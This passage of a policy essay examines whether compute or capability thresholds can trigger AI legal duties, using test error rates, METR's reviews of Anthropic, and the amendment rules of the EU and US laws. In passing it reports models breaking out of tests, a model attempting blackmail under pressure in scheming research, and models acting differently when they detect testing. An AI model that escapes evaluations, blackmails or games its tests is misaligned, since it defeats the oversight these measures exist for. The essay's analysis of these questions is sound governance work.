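The table assumes steady improvement, but improvement at OpenAI has not been steady. On 22 November 2026 the company published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers improve it with reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026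 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. Scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute.

The effect on a fixed compute threshold depends on how OpenAI achieved these gains. If it used far more compute, its better models are further above the line and the threshold works as intended. If it found better methods, each FLOP now yields more capability than it did in 2025, and the rates in the table may be too low. OpenAI published the losses without the compute totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments, taken together, and only in small part to AI automating the work.

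In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and scale up on hardware it already had. The break would then be a one-off catch-up, and progress should slow again afterward. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also mentions possible flaws in the data. OpenAI divided text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and its test set is small.

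Anthropic's figures support the catch-up explanation. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased internal model in November 2026. Loss therefore fell by 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.031 a year in the second, so Anthropic's pace rose about 1.7-fold, far less than sevenfold. The companies' losses can't be compared directly because they use different test sets, but comparing each company's change in pace is fair.

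A faster fall in loss also does not mean an equally faster rise in ability. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, so this evidence does not support multiplying the drift in the table by seven. The risk for a fixed threshold is that a jump can happen within months at a company whose record gave little warning.

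### Ways to get capability without the compute

Better algorithms are the most general way to get the same performance from fewer training operations. A developer can, for example, clean its training data or design a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. No legal definition adjusts for this, because the laws measure compute in raw operations.

Some of the biggest gains have come from methods applied after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had similar pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The laws include reinforcement learning in their compute totals, but this helps only when it uses a lot of compute. They also count a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pretraining, even where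 it adds far more capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", can keep most of the compute used to make a model out of the legal count. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token and writes a trillion tokens of private training material, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Training the student takes another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's rules count only the last two amounts, so the student's total is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. Including the teacher's training, the company used more than 40 times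 as much compute.

A developer can also build on an existing model instead of starting from nothing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists several techniques from earlier research: fine-tuning a small pretrained model, taking components from other models, and expanding a small model into a larger one. The legal counts of training compute handle this fairly well when one company does all the work, but less well when it starts from another developer's model.

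The last way is to spend computation while the model is answering. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt to attack a program has a one in ten chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The attacker has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy in hacking, because an attack either works or doesn't, but much harder in biology. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that spends more computation while answering. Software that lets a model use tools and keep a memory can add ability in a similar way.

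| Route | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Not counted | Not counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Distillation | Private training data from the teacher counted; the teacher's own training not counted | Unclear, because the list of what counts doesn't name it |
| Reuse of existing models | Merged models counted; a company that modifies another's model has duties only above a third of the original compute | Fine-tuning and other material modifications counted |
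| Computation while answering | Not counted | Not counted |

In late 2024, developers began to rely heavily on both reinforcement learning and computation while answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. In April 2026, it found that progress had sped up around late 2024 on three of four measures of capability. The fourth, based on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. Because the two methods spread together, it is unclear from these trends how much each contributed, but a legal count of training operations includes only reinforcement learning, not computation while answering.

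Some researchers want to limit pretraining loss instead of compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms, but it misses everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, so a cap set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Loss is also easy to manipulate, more so than compute. Larsen and colleagues note that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinitely bad loss.

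### Can compute still work as a first filter?

The best defence of compute thresholds is that a first filter only has to include every model worth testing. It can also include others, and it doesn't have to rank models correctly. This defence holds up reasonably well at 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 are all on Epoch AI's list of models above that figure, and how compute would rank them doesn't affect whether the EU covers them.

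OpenAI's o1-mini is a harder case. Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, because it is small. Yet it scored about 137 on the capabilities index when it came out in September 2024. GPT-4.5, released five months later, got the same score with an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the index, which agree to within about two points on other OpenAI models. So the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could already miss a model as capable as one trained with more than six times that much compute. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only if its officials noticed it.

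A threshold of 10^26 has to be defended as a way to identify frontier developers rather than capable models. McCandlish said that "most" of the year's Claude models were below it. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post about the disclosure, points out that the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above it. American laws treat a company that has trained one such model as a frontier developer, so Anthropic may well be covered however much compute it used for the others. But duties tied to a particular frontier model would not apply to models below the threshold, however capable they are.

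Even the developer test could eventually fail. Kaplan expects that a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP for a single model, 机器之心 reports. A newcomer that did so would never count as a frontier developer under these laws. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute may therefore still identify the leaders after the compute used for any one model no longer does. This supports looking at the company's spending as well, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

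Differences in efficiency also make training compute a less reliable way to rank the leading developers by capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, a compute threshold is less strict for the developer with the best methods. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. That is hard to check because Anthropic doesn't know how much compute its rivals use, but it would fit what happened in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower and OpenAI reported the attack under the AI Act.

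Anthropic has some credibility on this point because its disclosure goes against its interests. The disclosure gave competitors useful information, and the company has supported a lower threshold since June even though it expects one to cover more of its own models than of most other developers'. A threshold of 10^25 is a defensible place to start asking questions, though not a good measure of danger, provided that a developer with a harmless model can get it exempted and that officials also look for dangerous models below the threshold. The American threshold has become too high for that purpose.

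### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a chart of test scores against training compute for models on both sides of a compute threshold, with each model's compute calculated under the same legal rules. The tests should cover the abilities that lawmakers worry about, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, because a general capability index can rise for reasons that have little to do with either.

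Across a range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, compute will almost certainly predict scores well, because a model at the top has had 100,000 times as much training compute as one at the bottom. But a legal threshold depends on how well compute predicts capability near the threshold itself. If several models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP have a dangerous ability, a threshold of 10^26 misses them, however strong the overall correlation. The chart should therefore give two figures for each possible threshold: the share of dangerous models that fall below it and the share of models above it that are harmless. Somebody would have to update these figures every year or so, because the compute needed for each ability keeps falling.

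Developers have most of this information but publish little of it. Anthropic has released losses and capability scores for its models but only a general statement about compute. It could also publish a compute range for each model, such as below 10^25, between 10^25 and 10^26, or above 10^26, which would reveal much less than an exact total. The European AI Office receives compute estimates for models above its threshold and can ask other providers for theirs, so it is best placed to draw the chart, but it would have to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report or of detecting distillation.

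Testers would also have to decide how much computation each model may use while answering. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would look fairly harmless in a test that allows one attempt and dangerous in a test that allows 20, though its training compute is the same.

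## Can capability be measured well enough to trigger a legal duty?

Near the American threshold, training compute no longer reliably separates the most capable models from the rest, which strengthens the case for testing models directly. But a test that triggers a legal duty needs to be more reliable than one used only for research. A researcher who gets a doubtful result can run a better test later, whereas under a capability threshold, a doubtful result may cost a company millions of dollars in safeguards or let it release a dangerous model without them.

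A test that triggers a legal duty should meet five requirements:

1. Testers who repeat it get the same result.
2. The score has a known link to real harm.
3. A developer can't change the score without also changing the danger.
4. The result arrives early enough for somebody to act on it.
5. The company can challenge the result in court.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges what to consider before admitting scientific evidence at trial, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and its known rate of error. Judges are more lenient when they review a regulator's decision, but a company's lawyers would still ask how often a capability test is wrong.

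### Chance errors near the threshold

Part of that error rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least 50 out of 100 hacking tasks, which the testers draw at random from a large pool. A model's score varies with the tasks they draw, with a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)), where p is the model's true rate, the share of the whole pool it would complete. For a model with a true rate near 50%, that is about five tasks.

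A model with a true rate of 45% will reach the threshold score of 50 about 18% of the time, since that takes only about one standard deviation of luck. The law then covers it by mistake. A model with a true rate of 55% will score below 50, and is wrongly left uncovered, about 13% of the time. The first figure is higher because a score of exactly 50 counts as crossing the threshold.

With 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation grows to about 16 tasks, but the distance between 45% and 50% grows to 50, so both errors fall to about 0.1%. The law would still wrongly cover a model with a true rate of 49% about 27% of the time, but that matters less because such a model is hardly safer than one at 51%.

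These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but test designers often write groups of similar tasks. Suppose the 100 tasks consisted of 25 groups of four, and a model always solved either all four tasks in a group or none. The test would be only as informative as one with 25 tasks, and both errors would be about 31%. A regulator therefore needs to know how varied the tasks are as well as how many there are. Large, varied sets are affordable for short questions, but expensive for tasks that take an expert days to write and check.

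### The same model with different scores

Adding tasks doesn't help if the score depends on how testers run them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) takes two measures of consistency from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is high if a model gives the same answer when testers repeat a prompt. Parallel-forms reliability is high if the model does equally well on different versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. If a model's results on a benchmark are unstable, the benchmark cannot predict the model's behaviour even in the narrow setting it tests.

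Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

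The drop probably overstates how unreliable these models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. But the same five models scored 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough. A law that set a 90% threshold without specifying the scoring rule could therefore cover all five or miss most or all of them, depending on the rule used.

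How the law should score repeated attempts at a test depends on the danger. A hacker can keep trying, so the law should count a hacking task as completed if any of several attempts works. A safeguard has to work every time, so the law should score a safeguard test by its worst result.

A model's score can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *AlienBench* (2026) asked ten models to invent alien creatures and scored how much the creatures differed from familiar life. When the researchers reworded the request in five ways, the scores shifted and the ranking of the models partly changed. *AlienBench* doesn't test dangerous abilities, but tests that do also rely on prompts. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that the results of safety tests can depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice and how testers arrange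 the options.

The testers' effort probably matters most. The model that completes 45% of hacking tasks in one attempt would complete 1 − 0.55^3, or 83%, with three tries at each task if its attempts were independent. The real gain would be smaller, because some tasks are beyond the model no matter how often it tries. Still, a change in the testers' budget could move the score by much more than the ten points between a 45% model and a 55% one. Better software tools, more time and a skilled prompt writer can have similar effects.

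A legal test has to specify how many attempts, which tools and how much time a model gets, and those conditions go out of date as attackers find better ways to use models. The test also has to be safe to run. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access after its own models broke out of tests. Attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model can do for them.

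### From a score to a danger

A grading method can be perfectly repeatable and still contain errors that change which model looks better. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found this when it examined how software graded models' answers to 41 questions about a collection of documents. The study was small, with one author checking 84 answers by hand, but that is enough to show that such errors are possible.

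The larger difficulty is that nobody can ethically test the harm itself. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, so they use stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory methods or practical work with a harmless organism. A low score is fairly good evidence of safety if the task is an easy, necessary step towards a biological weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a person who can do one step may fail at the next.

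A low score on a stand-in test can be evidence that a model is safe, but that evidence disappears once models do well on the test. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart. Popular general benchmarks had reached that point by early 2026, with scores above 90%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The paper introduces Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be as hard as experts could make them. The top score rose from 8.3% when the exam came out in January 2025 to 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade the leading physics benchmarks and reported both faulty evaluations and near-saturation. A benchmark written into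 a statute could be useless within a year or two.

Tests of dangerous abilities also saturate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, reports that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can do AI research. The company then had to rely on less direct evidence, which is harder to defend in court.

Tests of what a model would choose to do are weaker still. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025 criticised research on whether models scheme against their developers for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In the best-known example, Anthropic's researchers repeatedly closed off a model's other options until it attempted blackmail. As the lead author argued, this showed what the model could do under pressure, but it did not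 show how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use. A legal threshold based on what a model can do avoids some of this dispute.

Developers can also affect scores by testing a model half-heartedly or by training it on the test questions. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. Keeping the questions secret, as with the NSA's benchmark, guards against training on them, and Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of theirs. But secrecy also weakens a company's right to challenge a result, because it can't easily contest a score on questions it has never seen. A law could let an independent expert examine the secret questions for the court, and testers could publish old questions once they stop using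 them.

### A threshold that eleven weeks of investigation did not settle

METR reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026, and its reviews show how hard a threshold can be to apply even when the developer cooperates. Some of the reviews concerned automated research and development (R&D), in which AI does the work of AI researchers. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

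Anthropic's February risk report argued that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In August Anthropic reported that its models had still not reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff.

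METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold is in the middle of both ranges. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, but their answers measured individual work, which doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

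The result also depends on what counts as the AI's contribution. Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline, just below the threshold, while the total pace met it. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that the "dramatic acceleration" described in Anthropic's policy had already happened.

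METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Those are good reasons not to publish the details, but a court could not uphold a fine on evidence that neither the judge nor the other side had seen, so a law would need a secure way to show it to them.

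The review also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time METR published it on 5 November, almost four months later, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models.

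Measuring how much AI speeds up a company is harder than testing whether a model can hack, because someone has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI. But METR had similar doubts about another part of the same risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

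A test can't support a legal finding that a model is safe if a dangerous model would also pass it.

### Margins, several tests and the burden of proof

Supporters of capability thresholds can answer many of these objections by designing the law to allow for measurement errors. For example, the law can set its threshold well below the capability level that worries legislators, so that a dangerous model is very unlikely to test below it. However, a lower threshold also covers many more harmless models.

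Another remedy is to use several tests. If three 100-task tests each have the error rates calculated above, both errors are less common when the law covers any model that crosses the threshold on at least two of them than when it relies on a single test. This works only if the tests fail for different reasons. Three tests run without internet access will all understate what a model can do online.

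The most important remedy is to shift the burden of proof to the developer. Normally, a regulator that wants to impose a duty has to show that a model has the dangerous ability. A law could instead assume that the model has it unless the developer shows otherwise. Suppose the developer has to show, with 95% confidence, that the model's true success rate on the test tasks is below 50%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would complete 41 or fewer of 100 tasks less than 5% of the time, so the developer would need a score of 41 or lower. With 1,000 tasks, the developer would need 473 or lower.

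The table gives the approximate error rates for each rule.

| Rule for covering a model | Chance of covering a 45% model | Chance of missing a 55% model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 of 100 tasks | 18% | 13% |
| At least 500 of 1,000 tasks | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wide margin: at least 40 of 100 tasks | 87% | 0.1% |
| At least 50 of 100 on two of three tests | 9% | 5% |
| Developer must prove a rate below 50%, with 100 tasks | 76% | 0.3% |
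| Developer must prove a rate below 50%, with 1,000 tasks | 7% | Below 0.1% |

When the developer must prove that a model falls below the threshold, a small test rarely exempts the dangerous model but usually leaves the safer one subject to the duty as well. The developer of the safer model can then escape the duty by paying for a larger test. When the regulator has the burden of proof, vague evidence favours the developer, who has little reason to improve it. The EU's rebuttable presumption already places the burden on the developer when a model exceeds a compute threshold.

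One objection is that developers can seldom prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 100 out of 100 attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For the worst harms, testers may therefore need to run thousands of attempts, or use a task where they understand why the model fails.

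The reversed burden also rewards weak testing, since a developer that gives its model poor tools will get the low score it wants. The law would have to require a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, and an independent party to check that effort. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and consider the two highest not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the top level. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the software around a model changes, so they propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when one no longer holds.

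### How drug regulators test for a rare danger

Medicine regulators have worked with a reversed burden of proof and a disputed proxy for about two decades. In the 1990s doctors found that terfenadine, a hay fever drug, and cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause a rare and sometimes fatal heart rhythm disturbance. Ordinary trials can't reliably detect something so rare, so regulators look at the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and reset with each beat, measured on an electrocardiogram.

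Under E14, an international guideline from 2005, the developer of most new drugs has to show that the drug barely lengthens the heart's QT interval. The upper end of the 95% confidence range for the increase has to be below 10 milliseconds. A small or careless study produces a wide range and fails, so companies pay for good ones.

The guideline also deals with the problem that METR found in Anthropic's methods. The study normally has to include a drug, often the antibiotic moxifloxacin, that is known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the researchers can't detect that effect, a finding of no effect from the new drug doesn't count. An AI law could likewise require testers to show that their methods detect a dangerous ability in a model known to have it. That is practical for hacking, where older models with known abilities exist. For biological weapons, training such a model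 on purpose would create the danger the law is meant to prevent.

Scientists have long argued about how well the QT interval predicts a dangerous heart rhythm. Amiodarone, an established heart drug, lengthens the interval considerably but rarely causes that rhythm. Regulators kept the test partly because its consequences are moderate. A drug that exceeds the test's threshold isn't banned automatically, but its developer has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials. In 2015 regulators revised their guidance to accept another way of analysing the data.

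The comparison is limited because drug regulators could check their proxy against patients who had been harmed. Hacking tests come closest to that position, since the incidents of 2026 left records of what particular models did to real systems. Biology has no such record, so a threshold there will depend on stand-in tasks and expert judgement for the foreseeable future. Such a threshold can reasonably trigger reporting, outside testing and temporary security measures, as long as a developer can end these requirements by providing better evidence. A law that blocked a model's release because of a single score would be much harder to defend.

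## Who may change a threshold, and how fast?

Compute totals, test scores and spending figures all go out of date, so a law that uses any of them needs somebody with the power to change the number. Quick changes make it harder for a company planning a training run months ahead to know whether the law will cover it. Giving the power to an agency also reduces accountability, because voters can't remove an official who extends the law too far, as they can a legislator. Laws and bills on frontier AI balance speed, predictability and accountability in very different ways.

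### The amending clauses

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which classifies models, requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and it can add benchmarks and indicators for identifying high-impact capabilities. It also judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for a review. By contrast, the Commission acknowledges that it must review the act's list of high-risk uses every year.

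Article 97 governs the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. The act goes through unless a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council blocks it within three months. Either institution can extend that period by another three months, and the act can go through early if both approve it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

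Under California's SB 53, thresholds change only if the legislature passes a bill. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology and send recommendations to the legislature. Maldonado contrasts this arrangement with the Commission's power to act. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027.

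Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not to lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with its reasons. A change must go through the ordinary process of proposal and public comment, and it can't take effect until 180 days after the final text appears.

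Congress would keep the tightest control under S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of which systems are covered, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution, which, like a law, needs approval from both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. One advantage over the FRONTIER Act is that the Secretary could propose a completely different test, such as one based on capability. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that has lapsed, would have had the Commerce Department recommend changes to Congress every two years.

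### One discovery under each law

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a laboratory publishes a training method that produces equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen used to take 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and now takes 2 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold but still above the European one. Models with other abilities that used to take 2 × 10^25 FLOP now fall below the European threshold too.

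The table assumes that both federal bills are in force, that the Commission needs four months to prepare a delegated act, and that an American agency needs nine months to write a regulation.

| Law | Can an official lower the threshold? | Earliest date for a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | August 2027, or November if the Parliament or Council takes more time |
| California's SB 53 | No, only recommend it | January 2028 through an ordinary bill, or January 2029 if legislators wait for the next annual report |
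| FRONTIER Act | No | Never, unless Congress passes a new law |
| S. 2938 | No, only propose it | Some time after October 2027, if Congress passes a joint resolution |

California could move faster with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Executive Order 14409 might allow the quickest response, because the director of the NSA can adjust the order's classified benchmark without any of these steps, but that scheme is voluntary.

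The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold without an objection period. This works for a handful of models. If 50 developers adopted the new method, officials would have to find and assess every model. A lower threshold would then work better because it obliges developers to come forward.

The Commission may not have to lower the threshold at all. The leading laboratories would use the new method too, and their largest models would also improve. The AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so a small model that matches last year's leaders may not qualify. The model that helps with a pathogen would be just as dangerous as before, but the Commission's task under Article 51(3) is to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art.

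### A power that can only raise the line

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, which makes sense if progress mainly causes the law to cover too many developers. In that case, chips get cheaper, more companies train models above 10^26 FLOP, and many of those models turn out to be harmless. The Under Secretary can then raise the threshold so that the law no longer covers their developers. Companies gain some certainty, because no official can bring them under the law by changing the number. Congress also avoids letting an agency expand its own jurisdiction, which is a reasonable concern.

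The Under Secretary can't set the threshold below 10^26 FLOP, so this power can't correct under-coverage. Once a dangerous model needs only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, any increase puts the threshold further above it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, so this requirement conflicts with the 10^26 minimum.

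The spending tests have the same flaw. If the new method also cuts the cost of development, a company could build a dangerous model for far less than the $1 billion in spending that would make it a large frontier developer, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. A leading company that has already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would remain a frontier developer, so the gap mostly benefits newcomers. States could not easily fill this gap, because the bill would override much of their legislation on frontier AI.

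An increase may also be hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 and then finds a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^26. Going back to 10^26 would be a decrease. A court might allow it, since agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, but the developer would challenge the change. An official who foresaw that challenge might hesitate to raise the threshold, even if most of the models above it were harmless.

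Delay also matters when raising a threshold. On the assumptions above, if the Under Secretary began a regulation on 1 January 2027, it would take effect in late March 2028. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest training runs would be more than five times bigger by then, so the Under Secretary would have to use evidence from 2026 models to set a threshold for 2028.

### The Commission's unused power

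There is no public sign that the Commission has used its power to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July that the Commission would brief EU governments in September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism.

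The Commission's research service also published an outside study, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025). It recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably carry no systemic risk. The aim was to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly. The study's forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, so the regulator's workload was very uncertain.

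In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had called for one. In September the published text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25. Even if the Commission adopted a change in December 2026, the objection period would normally run until March 2027.

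The 2026 amendment of the AI Act took the slower route, but with a deadline and strong pressure from industry, it went from proposal to entry into force in about eight months. An official power that needs no vote in advance went unused for longer than that, so political will seems to have mattered more than procedure.

The Commission also faced a difficulty because there are reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Erben and colleagues explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since developers need less compute for the same ability, while society's growing defences and the regulator's limited staff are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues treat lowering the threshold as a last resort, partly because doing so would bring old models under it, and prefer to deal with the spread of dangerous abilities by other means.

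Their advice to raise the threshold now looks mistaken. They assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, though they acknowledged that this was uncertain. If the Commission had followed the advice, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would have been below the threshold and lost the automatic presumption, and officials would have had to designate them individually. Leaving the threshold alone turned out better than making the change most people were requesting, though probably by luck.

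Still, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission considered the evidence and decided to keep the 10^25 threshold or never finished the review. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point, because the Under Secretary would have to publish a reasoned decision every two years even if nothing changed.

A fixed date would also let others enforce the duty in court. An EU law on biocides, chemicals that kill pests and germs, required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting substances by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. The criteria followed in 2017. Without a fixed date, anyone who sued over the AI threshold would first have to persuade the Court that a change was necessary, a technical question on which judges usually give the Commission wide discretion.

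### Fifteen years of raising a number

American export controls on computers offer the longest record of a government trying to keep a performance threshold up to date. By January 2001 the threshold was more than 400 times its 1991 level. Presidents could raise it without a vote in Congress, and computer manufacturers pressed them to do so.

News in 1997 that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory worried Congress. A defence act that November required exporters to give the government ten days' notice before selling a computer rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to countries such as China, Russia and India. The president could raise that threshold, but had to report the new figure to Congress 180 days before it took effect.

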